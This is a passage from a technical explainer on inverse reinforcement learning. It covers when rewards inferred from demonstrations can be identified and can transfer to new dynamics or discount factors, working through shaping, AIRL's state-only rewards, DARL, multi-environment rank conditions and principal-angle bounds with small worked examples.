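The cancellation above doesn't depend on the dynamics, so shaping is harmless in any environment as long as the reward still refers to the state the agent actually reaches. The left-hand column fails because the reward for the action has the old dynamics built into it. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that two rewards agree on every comparison between probability distributions over paths from the same state if and only if they differ only by shaping and multiplication by a positive constant.

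Recording rewards on transitions still doesn't fully solve the problem, because the right-hand column depends on a reward of 0 for going through door b into X, and we can't infer that reward from behaviour in the original building.

### Redistribution over next states

A second ambiguity arises when the reward depends on the next state. Behaviour depends only on an action's average reward, so an observer can't work out the reward for each state the action might lead to.

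An agent can spin a wheel or leave with a reward of 0. The wheel sends the agent to X or Y with equal probability, and the task then ends. The true reward is 1 for landing on X and 0 for landing on Y, so a spin is worth 0.5 on average. A reward of −10 for X and 11 for Y has the same average, so the agent's behaviour with this wheel can't show which of the two rewards is the true one.

The wheel then wears slightly, and the probability of X rises to 0.55. The two averages are now

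0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.55

0.55 × (−10) + 0.45 × 11 = −0.55

An agent with the true reward spins, and one with the other reward walks away. With more extreme rewards, a smaller change in the probabilities could have the same effect. Rewards of −300 for X and 301 for the other outcome also average 0.5 on the original wheel, but the average falls to about −0.1 when the probability of X rises to 0.501.

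Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution for any change in reward that preserves these averages. A transition that never occurs has no weight in the average, so S′-redistribution can give it any reward. The unlearnable reward for entering X through door b is an example.

### What behaviour in one environment reveals

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a known discount factor, dynamics and amount of randomness, two rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy if and only if a combination of shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. The same holds for Boltzmann-rational policies. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, also characterize which rewards on states and actions fit a soft-optimal policy.

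An optimal demonstrator reveals less. Skalse and colleagues show that one can construct every reward that leads to the same optimal actions as follows:

1. Give each state s any value Ψ(s).
2. Set the average reward of each optimal action so that, with the discounted value of the next state added, it comes to exactly Ψ(s).
3. Give every other action any lower average reward.

The values in step 1 can be absurd. In the two-room building, let Ψ be 0 for S, −100 for X and 50 for Y. Step 2 then requires a reward of 90 for taking door a, −10 for each step in X and 5 for each step in Y. Door b can have any reward below −45. Someone with these rewards hates room X, likes room Y, and goes to X only to collect 90 at the door, yet behaves exactly like the true demonstrator, who wants to be in X.

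If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, we can infer from the frequency of its mistakes that door b is worse by exactly 9, so door b's reward must be −54 once the other numbers are fixed. This removes one degree of freedom but leaves the others. An agent that optimizes this reward after the swap still takes door a and earns 0 of a possible 9 under the true reward.

These results are about entire policies. We can infer even less from recordings of an optimal demonstrator, because the demonstrator may never visit some states. Someone who always starts in S and takes door a never shows what they would do in Y. The rewards in Y can vary widely, as long as they don't make going there attractive.

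None of this matters to a learner that stays in the source environment. Every reward that fits a soft-optimal demonstrator ranks all policies there in the same order as the true reward. If the demonstrator is optimal and sometimes takes each optimal action, every reward that fits it has the same optimal policies as the true reward but may rank other policies differently. If the building had a third door, for example, an optimal demonstrator's behaviour wouldn't show which of the two unused doors was worse.

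Other kinds of evidence can narrow the set of rewards. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares short pieces of behaviour and errs more often when the pieces have similar rewards. With unlimited comparisons, the error rates reveal the reward of every transition that can occur. Comparisons without errors reveal less, because they show which piece is better but not by how much. Even comparisons with errors give no information about transitions that are impossible in the source environment, which are the ones that matter in the swapped building.

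### New dynamics and new discount factors

The wheel shows that one inferred reward can fail after a small change. Skalse and colleagues prove something more general. Let P₁ be the old dynamics, P₂ the new ones, and L any list of numbers, one for each state and action. For every true reward there is another reward that

- has the same average as the true one for every state and action under P₁, and so explains the behaviour equally well;
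- has the average L(s, u) under P₂ for every state and action where the dynamics differ.

The proof needs only two linear equations for each state and action. For the wheel, the unknowns are the rewards x and y for landing on X and Y:

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.55x + 0.45y = L

The solution is x = 10L − 4.5 and y = 5.5 − 10L. Setting L to −0.55 gives the earlier rewards of −10 and 11, and setting it to 100 gives 995.5 and −994.5. The equations always have a solution, because two different sets of probabilities that each add up to 1 can't be multiples of each other. So if the dynamics change for every state and action, the old behaviour places no limit on which behaviour is optimal under the inferred reward in the new environment.

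Skalse and Abate show that if the dynamics differ in even one state, some rewards that explain the same behaviour have different optimal policies in the new environment. They also measure how far apart such rewards can be, using a distance whose maximum is 1, the distance between a reward and its exact opposite. Whatever the demonstrator does, the rewards that explain it can be this far apart under the new dynamics.

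Skalse and Abate illustrate the result with a grid whose edges wrap around. On the slippery version, an agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other three moves work in the same way. On the dry version, every move goes exactly where the agent intends. The following two rewards produce the effect they describe:

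| Where the agent lands | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or down. On the dry grid, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. An observer who has seen only the slippery grid has no evidence for choosing between the two rewards.

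Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem, even if the dynamics stay the same. Shaping cancels only when the γ in its formula matches the agent's discount factor. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a three-state example in which an agent can go from the first state to the last directly or through the middle one.

Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 5, while the detour gives 0 on the first step and 10 on the second. With γ = 0.9, the detour is worth 9, so the demonstrator takes it. Shaping with a potential of 100 on the middle state adds 90 to the detour's first reward and subtracts 100 from its second. The rewards become 90 and −90, and the detour is still worth 90 − 0.9 × 90 = 9.

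If the learner discounts by 0.95 instead, it values the detour at 90 − 0.95 × 90 = 4.5 and takes the direct route. Under the true reward the detour is worth 9.5, so the transfer loss is 4.5. A larger potential would produce the same failure with a smaller difference between the discount factors. Skalse and Abate prove that no method whose data leave shaping undetermined can guarantee transfer to a different discount factor, except in environments where the agent's actions never affect where it goes. Rewards that fit the behaviour can again be the maximum distance apart.

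An engineer who shortens a robot's planning horizon to save computing time could run into problems, because the inferred reward may depend on large bonuses and penalties that cancel only at the demonstrator's discount factor.

### What the worst cases leave open

All these theorems show that a bad reward exists among those that fit, but an algorithm may not choose it. For example, on the original wheel, the pair of rewards with an average of 0.5 and the smallest sum of squares is 0.5 for each outcome. After the wheel wears, an agent with those rewards values a spin at 0.5 instead of the true 0.55, and still spins.

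According to Skalse and Abate, if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm looks for a simple reward, then only the ambiguity among simple rewards matters. The same reasoning applies to sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere. But the algorithm's preference has to match the demonstrator's reward. A preference for short rewards failed in the maze with wet floors, where "reach the goal" explained everything the demonstrator did.

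The results about new dynamics also depend on letting the reward vary with the next state. A reward that depends only on the state and action can't be redistributed across next states, which rules out the rewards of −10 and 11 for the two ends of the wheel and the second reward on the slippery grid. Skalse and Abate note that their theorems about new dynamics need not apply to rewards that ignore the next state.

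Shaping survives this restriction in the form

R′(s, u) = R(s, u) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, u)Φ(s′) − Φ(s), summing over the next states s′

where P is the *old* transition law. The penalty of 9 for action b came from this formula. Restricting the reward to states and actions therefore removes the most extreme failures but not the one in the two-room building. How much damage remains depends on the size of Φ and on how far the dynamics change. State-only rewards leave still less room for shaping.

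The results about discount factors have exceptions too. If only one transition has a reward, for instance, shaping can't turn one candidate into another. Such a restriction helps only if the demonstrator's reward satisfies it. In the wheel example, a model with one reward for spinning would estimate 0.5 and keep using that value after the wheel wears, because it can't represent that the demonstrator wants X and not Y. The error is small here, but it would grow if the wheel wore further.

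### Which forecasts economists can make

Economists reached similar conclusions by asking which forecasts they can trust when they can't identify people's payoffs. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) studies people or firms that repeatedly choose among a few actions. As before, influences that the economist can't see take the place of random mistakes. A counterfactual is a forecast of behaviour under changed conditions, and the data identify it if every payoff function that fits the observed behaviour gives the same forecast.

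With N states and k actions, there are N × k unknown payoffs, but choice frequencies provide only N × (k − 1) independent facts, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. One unknown number per state is left over, just as shaping has one potential per state. Kalouptsidi and colleagues choose one action as a reference and write the payoffs r_u of any other action as

r_u = A_u r_ref + b_u, with A_u = (I − γP_u)(I − γP_ref)⁻¹

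The observed choices and the dynamics determine b_u, but r_ref can be chosen freely. If only the dynamics change, the forecast is independent of r_ref exactly when every A_u stays the same. Most changes in dynamics alter at least one A_u, so the forecast then depends on r_ref.

In the two-room building, let r_X and r_Y be the unknown payoffs for each step in the two rooms, and suppose the demonstrator's mistakes show that door a is better by 9. After the doors are swapped, the formula gives

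advantage of a over b = 9 − 18(r_X − r_Y)

The true payoffs of 1 and 0 give −9, so the forecast is door b. The shaped reward, with payoffs of 0 in both rooms, gives +9, so the forecast is door a. The forecast depends on r_X − r_Y, which the old behaviour doesn't determine.

The effect of a toll at door a is much easier to forecast. A toll of t reduces door a's advantage to 9 − t under every reward that fits, including the shaped one, so door b becomes better once the toll exceeds 9. Earlier economists had proved that data identify the effect of adding a known amount to payoffs, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that data also identify what people will choose after losing one of their options. An inferred reward can therefore give reliable forecasts for some changes even though it would fail after a change in dynamics.

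The effect of a percentage change in reward is harder to forecast than that of a fixed change. Doubling the payoff in room X raises the value of door a by 18 under the true reward but has no effect under the shaped reward, where that payoff is zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the same problem arises in a version of Rust's study of bus engines that lets replacement costs vary with mileage in any way. In that version, the data would not identify the effect of raising those costs by 10%. Rust avoided this by assuming that replacement cost the same at every mileage and that running a new engine cost nothing.

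Such assumptions can change a forecast without making the fit any worse. In a simulated industry, Kalouptsidi and colleagues considered an economist who assumes that firms have no fixed costs. Staying in business then looks more profitable than it is, so the economist has to estimate high entry costs to explain why more firms don't enter, and high scrap values for firms that leave. A subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs is then so generous that firms in the model enter and leave repeatedly to collect it. Assuming a scrap value of zero instead makes the estimated entry costs too low, or even negative, and the model can predict a change in the wrong direction.

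Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same problem in real data on American farmland. Scott had earlier modelled when owners plant crops by assuming that some costs of switching land use were zero. The new study used land resale prices to estimate how valuable each state of the land was to its owner, and the estimates contradicted those zeros. Both models fit the planting decisions and gave the same forecast of how land use would respond to a lasting change in crop returns. But their forecasts for a rise in replanting costs, similar to a fertilizer tax, went in opposite directions. The resale prices provided information about the value of each state that planting decisions alone could not.

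Assumptions about the form of the payoffs can also make it possible to predict behaviour after the dynamics change. Many studies forecast how firms or consumers would respond if prices or demand became more volatile. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that most of these forecasts are identified under the payoff formulas the studies use, provided those formulas are correct.

Another approach is to estimate the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour and postpone choosing one. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli describe recent work that does this in *Offline Inverse RL*. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues take a similar approach to economic forecasts in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They calculate the range of forecasts that the data allow, then narrow it with mild assumptions.

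In the two-room building, the mild assumption that every reward lies between 0 and 1 is enough to identify the correct door after the swap. Under this assumption, the choice of door can contribute at most 1 to the observed advantage of 9, so the rooms must contribute at least 8. This makes r_X − r_Y at least 8/9, and the advantage of door a after the swap lies between −9 and −7. Door b is therefore better under every remaining reward. The calculation requires knowing that the original advantage was 9, which the observer infers from the demonstrator's mistakes. If the demonstrator never made a mistake, a reward of 1 for taking door a and 0 for everything else would also fit the behaviour, and a learner using it would enter room Y.

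## Rewards that depend only on the state

A learner can't mistake "take door a" for the goal if it may assign rewards only to states. In the two-room building, the demonstrator's mistakes show that door a is better than door b by 9. With no rewards on actions, the whole difference has to come from the rooms:

9(r_X − r_Y) = 9

Room X is therefore worth exactly 1 more per step than room Y, and a learner with this reward takes door b after the swap. Fu and colleagues built the restriction into adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), an algorithm that works on simulated robots with too many states to list.

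### How AIRL learns a reward

AIRL trains a policy to behave like the demonstrator. It also trains a discriminator, a model that estimates how likely it is that a given step came from the demonstrator and not from the policy. In the basic version the estimate is

D(s, u) = exp f(s, u) / ( exp f(s, u) + π(u | s) )

where f is a score that the algorithm learns. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
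2. Adjust f so that D is high on the demonstrator's steps and low on the policy's.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with log D − log(1 − D) as its reward.

The reward in step 3 simplifies to f − log π. The second term acts as an entropy bonus with σ = 1, so the policy moves toward soft-optimal behaviour for the reward f.

Once the policy matches the demonstrator, the discriminator's best output is always ½. Then exp f equals π, so f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. For a soft-optimal demonstrator with σ = 1, this is the advantage. In the two-room building, f is about −0.0001 for door a and −9.0001 for door b. These are the old advantages, which fail after the swap. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, points out that the score contains no more information than the demonstrator's choice frequencies, which economists have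 long used to compute the same quantity.

Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The reward term g is what the learner takes to the new environment. The other two terms have the form of potential shaping, and their purpose is to absorb whatever depends on the old dynamics. If each room offers a single idle action, the true rewards and the soft values fit the two-room building exactly:

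- door a: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9.0001 = −0.0001
- door b: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9.0001 = −9.0001

Here g is 1 in room X and 0 elsewhere, and h holds the values, which the learner discards. If g could also depend on the action, the split between g and h would be arbitrary. For example, g could equal the whole advantage and h could be zero.

### When the reward is unique

Fu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the case where the true reward depends only on the state. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states in the source environment are linked, and the learner finds a state-only reward with the same soft-optimal policy there as the true reward, then the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant. It is therefore disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

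The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ only by shaping. For some potential Φ,

R̂(s) − R(s) = γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. If the dynamics are deterministic, Φ must have the same value at every state the agent could move to from s. Because the links connect all states, Φ is then constant, and the two rewards differ by a constant.

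The mail-room building fails the condition. Door a leads to the mail room M and then to room X, and door b leads to room Y. M and Y are linked, but X is linked to neither, because M has only one exit. A reward of 1 for passing through M therefore explains the behaviour exactly as well as a reward of 1/9 for each step in X. If people could also wait in M, M and X would be linked, and an observer could tell whether the demonstrator wanted M or X from how often they waited.

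Ordinary grids can fail too. Suppose a robot on a chequered floor must move to a neighbouring square at every step, alternating between black and white. No black square is then linked to a white one. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 10 from every black one doesn't change the robot's decisions, because the bonus on each white square cancels the discounted penalty on the next black one (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0). But if an engineer then lets the robot stand still, the altered reward may lead it to stay on a white square instead of stopping at its goal on a black one.

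Fu and colleagues note that being able to stay put in every state is enough to link the states, provided the agent can always get from any state to any other. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the condition holds for standard benchmarks such as simulated robots and Atari games.

Links alone are also not enough when outcomes are random. Suppose one door leads to Y, and another leads to X or Z with equal probability. The three rooms are linked, but as with the wheel, the demonstrator's choices reveal only the average of X and Z, so a learner could mistake Z for the good room. The exact condition, from Cao and colleagues, is that only constant potentials have the same average next value under every action. Links guarantee this for deterministic dynamics, and also for random dynamics if each state offers as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

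AIRL has another problem in random environments. Its score includes h(s′), which depends on where the agent lands, but the advantage it should match does not. Kang describes a 2024 method by Zhan and colleagues that replaces h(s′) with an average computed from a learned model of the dynamics. This makes an exact fit possible but leaves the ambiguity between X and Z. Kang also stresses that AIRL's guarantee assumes training reaches its exact optimum. *f-IRL* (2020), a later method that also learns state-only rewards, relies on the same linking condition.

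Fu and colleagues also prove a converse: if the true reward is state-only, a learned reward that works under all dynamics must be state-only too. Their proof uses an example much like the swapped doors. A shorter argument uses dynamics in which all actions have the same effect. The true reward then gives the agent no reason to prefer any action, so a learned reward that favours one leads to the wrong policy.

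The converse is too strong as worded because it also covers rewards that depend on the next state. Potential shaping defined on transitions depends on the next state but leaves the optimal policy unchanged under all dynamics. The converse holds for rewards that depend only on the state and action.

### The transfer experiments

In Fu and colleagues' random 16-state environments, where rewards that depended on actions had failed to transfer, the true reward was given for being in one particular state. AIRL's state-only version recovered this reward up to a constant. After the transitions changed, the recovered reward led to the same performance as the true one. The proof for AIRL assumes deterministic dynamics, but random transitions easily meet Cao and colleagues' broader condition. Comparing the four actions in each of the 16 states gives 48 equations for 16 potentials, and in general only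 constant potentials satisfy them all.

In the maze whose opening moved from left to right, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", that had learned to run forwards. The experimenters then shrank and disabled two of its front legs. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs.

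| What the disabled ant used | Mean score over five runs |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| State-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from GAN-GCL | −43.4 |
| State-action reward from GAN-GCL | −44.8 |
| Copied policy | −58.8 |

GAN-GCL is an earlier adversarial design whose discriminator classifies whole runs instead of single steps. It did badly even in the original environments, and restricting it to state-only rewards did not help. The copied policy came from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy against a discriminator without trying to recover a reward. The policy performed almost perfectly before the change.

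AIRL's reward closed about half of the gap between the copied policy and the true reward. Fu and colleagues describe their overall results as "optimal or near-optimal", which overstates the ant result. The restriction to states may not be the only reason for the improvement. In the robot experiments, the reward term was a linear function while the shaping term was a neural network, so AIRL also favored simple rewards.

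Restricting the reward to the state lowered AIRL's scores when the robot and its environment stayed the same. With 50 demonstrations of a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 if the reward could depend on actions and 891.9 if it could not. The demonstrator scored 1,811.2. The loss was smaller for the intact ant (1,238.6 against 1,089.3) and slight for a swimming robot.

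### Effort, fuel and forbidden actions

A state-only reward can't penalize effort, fuel use, or an action that leaves no trace in the state. If the demonstrator cares about these, the learner has to attribute their effects on the demonstrator's behavior to the states.

Suppose door a is heavy, and pushing it gives the demonstrator a reward of −4. Its advantage over door b falls from 9 to 5, so a learner whose reward function can depend only on the state concludes that room X gives a reward of 5/9 per step. This does no harm if the doors are swapped. But suppose a builder makes door b lead to X through an empty corridor and leaves door a unchanged. The demonstrator would now take the corridor, for a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The learner values the corridor at 4.5 and the heavy door at 5, so it chooses the door and gets a true return of 9 − 4 = 5. Its transfer loss is 8.1 − 5 = 3.1.

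A designer can account for effort by including the last action in the state. The reward for the state "in X, having used door a" can then include a penalty for using the heavy door. But after a swap, the agent arrives "in X, having used door b". This state never occurred in the old building, so the old behaviour gives no evidence about its reward.

Cao and colleagues show how to test the restriction. A state-only reward can explain a soft-optimal policy only if some set of values v, one per state, satisfies

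σ [ log π(u | s) − log π(u₀ | s) ] = γ ( E[v(s′) | s, u] − E[v(s′) | s, u₀] )

for every state s and action u, where u₀ is a fixed reference action. With 16 states and four actions, 16 values have to satisfy 48 equations, so a demonstrator who cares about effort would usually give themselves away. The building with the heavy door provides only one equation, and the wrong reward satisfies it.

Kang prefers the economists' alternative of fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in each state and estimating the others. This allows rewards to depend on actions and works with random dynamics. Kang calls it a normalization, not a restriction, because some reward of this form fits any behaviour. For the reward to transfer, though, the fixed values have to be correct. In the two-room building, setting the rewards of door b and of idling in either room to zero again gives a reward of 9 for taking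 door a, which doesn't transfer.

### Which failures come from training

Later attempts to reproduce AIRL's transfer results had mixed success. Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the algorithm that trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), which needs less data because it reuses experience from earlier policies. With the state-only reward, the agent still solved the altered maze, though results varied widely between runs. The disabled ant did not learn to walk. Arnob suggests that the leg sizes in the original experiment may have made the task easier.

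Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute AIRL's poor transfer to the training algorithm. They argue that soft actor-critic (SAC) makes the updates noisier while AIRL is still learning the reward, because it reuses old experience. They therefore used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from fresh experience, in the source environment and SAC in the target environment. They tested this combination on three maze changes and two altered ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. In all five cases it performed nearly as well as SAC with the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly. AIRL's shortfall on the original ant may therefore be partly due to the training algorithm rather than the state-only reward.

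Their theory is less convincing. They propose a simpler condition for recovering the reward:

rank(P − I) = N − 1

Here N is the number of states, I is the identity matrix, and P contains the transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy. They prove that large random matrices almost always satisfy the condition, and conclude that AIRL's requirements on the environment are easy to meet.

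But P averages over the demonstrator's actions, so it loses the differences between actions that identify the reward. The chequered floor satisfies the rank condition, since the robot can get from any square to any other, yet the learner can't rule out the extra 9 on white squares and −10 on black ones. The random matrices also describe an agent that can jump from almost any state to any other in one step. Zhang and colleagues allow for some obstacles, but a robot in a maze can reach only a few neighbouring positions in one step.

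### Keeping actions in the reward

*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* presents DARL, a method that lets the reward depend on actions but limits how much information about the dynamics the reward can contain. DARL compresses the state and the action separately before passing them to the discriminator, and it penalizes the compressed versions for containing information that predicts the next state. Without that information, the discriminator can't easily build the training environment's transitions into the reward.

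DARL also addresses a problem the theorems about ambiguity don't cover. Because the discriminator trains against a policy that keeps improving, it gradually gets worse at judging bad behaviour. In a test with GAIL on the half-cheetah, the final discriminator gave higher rewards to poor runs than to good ones. Such a reward can mislead an agent learning from scratch. DARL therefore saves the discriminator every five rounds and averages the rewards from all the saved copies. Fu and colleagues had used a milder remedy, adding behaviour from the previous 20 rounds to the discriminator's training data.

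DARL's developers tested it on four simulated robots, with gravity ranging from about half to nearly twice normal strength. They trained new policies with each learned reward and counted how often that reward agreed with the true reward about whether an update improved or worsened the policy.

| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, with actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
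| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Walker | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

Policies trained with DARL's reward also scored about as well as those trained with the true reward. On the half-cheetah, removing the penalty did not hurt performance under normal gravity, but the robot learned nothing once gravity changed.

These results show that a reward doesn't have to be state-only to transfer in practice. They may overstate DARL's advantage over AIRL, since Zhang and colleagues later got good transfer from state-only rewards on other tasks by changing the training algorithm. DARL has no guarantee like the one for linked states, and its performance depends heavily on the strength of the penalty, because too strong a penalty removes information the reward depends on. Changing gravity is also an easier test than swapping doors, because each motor still pushes in the same direction. Villin and colleagues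 instead collect demonstrations under several sets of dynamics, so that the behaviour can rule out rewards that fit only one of them.

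## Learning one reward from several environments

If an observer watches the demonstrator in both the original and the swapped building, the two sets of behaviour together reveal what neither reveals alone. Let d be the reward for using door a minus the reward for using door b, and let Δ be the reward per step in room X minus the reward per step in room Y. The demonstrator's mistakes show that door a is better by 9 in the original building and worse by 9 after the swap:

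d + 9Δ = 9

d − 9Δ = −9

Adding the equations gives d = 0, and subtracting them gives Δ = 1, so the demonstrator wants to be in room X and has no preference between the doors. The observer has to assume that the demonstrator pursues the same reward in both buildings, but not that the reward depends only on the state.

### Letting the learner design the tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a learner that can choose the tasks in which it watches a person. They split the person's reward into a lasting part, which the learner doesn't know, and a known part for the current task. For a driver, the lasting part might include courtesy to pedestrians, while the task might be to park. The lasting part depends only on the state and lies between −1 and 1.

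Their learner uses one simple environment. In each state, the person can stay put or move to a reference state, which has a reward of 0 and no exit. Suppose the lasting reward of some state is 0.3. With no task reward, the person stays, so the lasting reward is at least 0. The learner then adds a task reward of −0.5 to that state, and the person leaves, so the lasting reward is below 0.5. With a task reward of −0.25, the person stays again, so the lasting reward is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each demonstration halves the range, and seven bring the error below 0.01. One demonstration covers every state, so the number needed doesn't grow with the number of states.

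Amin and colleagues note that a slightly longer proof works when the learner can change only the dynamics. Suppose a person can stay in room Z or take a door that leads to X with probability p and to Y otherwise. If X is worth 1, Y is worth 0 and Z is worth 0.3, the person takes the door when p exceeds 0.3. By varying p, the learner can find where Z's value lies between those of X and Y. Cao and colleagues point out that changes to the environment reveal an optimal demonstrator's reward only up to a constant and a positive scale factor, neither of which affects optimal behaviour.

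Few learners can design their tasks this freely, so Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even the worst possible one. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal would lose more than ε. With N states, the number of corrections is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), where d = N − 1. The learner might never find the reward. For instance, if the same task keeps coming back, the learner finds out nothing new, but copying the first demonstration is then good enough.

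### The rank condition

Cao and colleagues show that two environments are typically enough if the demonstrators are soft-optimal. Their starting point is that the reward follows from a soft-optimal policy and its values:

R(s, u) = σ log π(u | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, u) V(s′), summing over the next states s′

With one demonstrator, any choice of V gives a reward that fits the behaviour. A second demonstrator with the same reward but different dynamics gives another expression for R(s, u), with its own policy, values and transition probabilities. The two expressions must be equal for every state and action, which gives kN equations for 2N unknown values when there are N states and k actions.

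The equations can never determine all 2N values, because adding a constant to the reward changes the values without changing behaviour. The best possible result is therefore 2N − 1 independent equations. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. For each action u, let P₁ᵘ and P₂ᵘ be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, and place the blocks

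[ I − γP₁ᵘ , I − γP₂ᵘ ]

on top of one another. The two demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2N − 1, where the rank counts the independent rows.

The two-room building has three states, so the required rank is 5. There are six equations, one for each state-action pair. But inside each room both actions do the same thing in both versions of the building, so two of the equations are duplicates and the rank is only 4. This leaves the reward in S undetermined. The agent spends exactly one step there whatever it does, so that reward can't influence its choices.

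Suppose that in the swapped building, action b in room X leads back to S. The two equations for room X now differ, so the rank is 5 and the demonstrators' behavior determines the whole reward up to a constant. If q is the reward in S, staying in X is worth 0.9(1 − q) more than going back, ignoring the entropy bonus. The observer can therefore work out q from how often the demonstrator goes back.

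Without that information, a learner might get the reward for S badly wrong. If it had seen only the original and swapped doors and gave S a reward of 5, it would do well in both. But in the building with the way back, it would walk in and out of room X forever to collect the reward in S, and its true return would be 4.7 instead of 9.

Demonstrators with different discount factors can be used instead of environments with different dynamics. A demonstrator with γ = 0.5 finds door a better by only 1 in the original building, so d + Δ = 1. Together with d + 9Δ = 9, this again gives d = 0 and Δ = 1. Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors in one environment are enough to identify the reward under exactly the condition that makes one demonstrator enough to identify a state-only reward. The method therefore fails on the chequered floor, where no black square has a link to a white one.

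### Transfer without finding the whole reward

In some environments, no number of demonstrators can reveal the full reward. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, one that changes over time but isn't affected by the agent or the rest of the state. For example, a person who gets an extra reward of 5 whenever the sun shines behaves just like one who doesn't, because neither can influence the weather. But missing this information does no harm in any new environment where the weather remains outside the agent's control.

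Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer to a particular target environment. Every reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour in two source environments leads to optimal behaviour in a third if and only if watching a demonstrator in the third would reveal nothing new about the reward. This condition can also be tested using matrix ranks. The buildings with the original and swapped doors fail the test when the target is the building with the way back to S, but pass when the target is a building where the doors sometimes lead to the wrong room.

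They tested both conditions in small environments:

- In 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35.
- On a grid with a randomly changing wind, the reward was never fully identifiable. After four demonstrators with different wind patterns, further ones added nothing, and the inferred reward led to optimal behaviour under new patterns.
- In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest, productivity varied outside the firm's control. The rank was 552 instead of the required 799, but rewards learned at two low levels of volatility still predicted the firm's behaviour at a much higher one.

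In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues could also recover the exact reward when they assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, remaining capital and new investment.

### Environments that differ too little

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each demonstrator's policy exactly, but a real observer has to estimate it from a limited number of choices. Cao and colleagues warned that some pairs of environments would make the equations very sensitive to errors in that estimate.

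In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour show that a learned reward can transfer badly even when the two source environments satisfy the rank condition. In the two-state example described earlier, a reward with the opposite sign fits two demonstrators almost perfectly but has a transfer loss of about 4.81 in a third environment.

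In the first source environment, actions have no effect, so the demonstrator chooses at random whatever the reward is. In the second, one action in the unrewarded state raises the agent's probability of staying there by a small amount β. If β is 0.01 and σ is 1, a demonstrator with the true reward takes this action about 49.8% of the time, and one with the reversed reward about 50.2%. An observer would need roughly 200,000 recorded choices in that state to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. The rank is the required 3 for any β above zero, so the test does not detect this problem.

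The third environment makes the sign of the reward matter. The figure of 4.81 comes from dynamics in which the rewarded state has no exit and the agent can choose whether to leave the unrewarded one. An agent with the reversed reward that starts in the unrewarded state deliberately stays there. (The paper prints slightly different dynamics, under which the loss would be only about 1.1.)

### Principal angles

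Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how much two environments differ. If each possible reward is a point on a map, one demonstrator's behaviour narrows the true reward down to a line. A second demonstrator's behaviour gives another line, and the true reward is where the two cross. With limited data, each line becomes a band. Bands that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small patch, but nearly parallel bands overlap in a long strip that may contain rewards far from the true one.

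Real sets of rewards have many more dimensions than a map, and principal angles extend the angle between two lines to these spaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one set and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among the remaining directions. Here the first is always zero, because neither demonstrator reveals the constant. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. In the two-state example, θ₂ shrinks in proportion to β. For the original building and the swapped one with a way back to S, θ₂ is about 9 degrees.

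Their main theorem covers an inferred reward for which both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal. Its transfer loss under any dynamics is at most

C ε̂ / sin²(θ₂/2)

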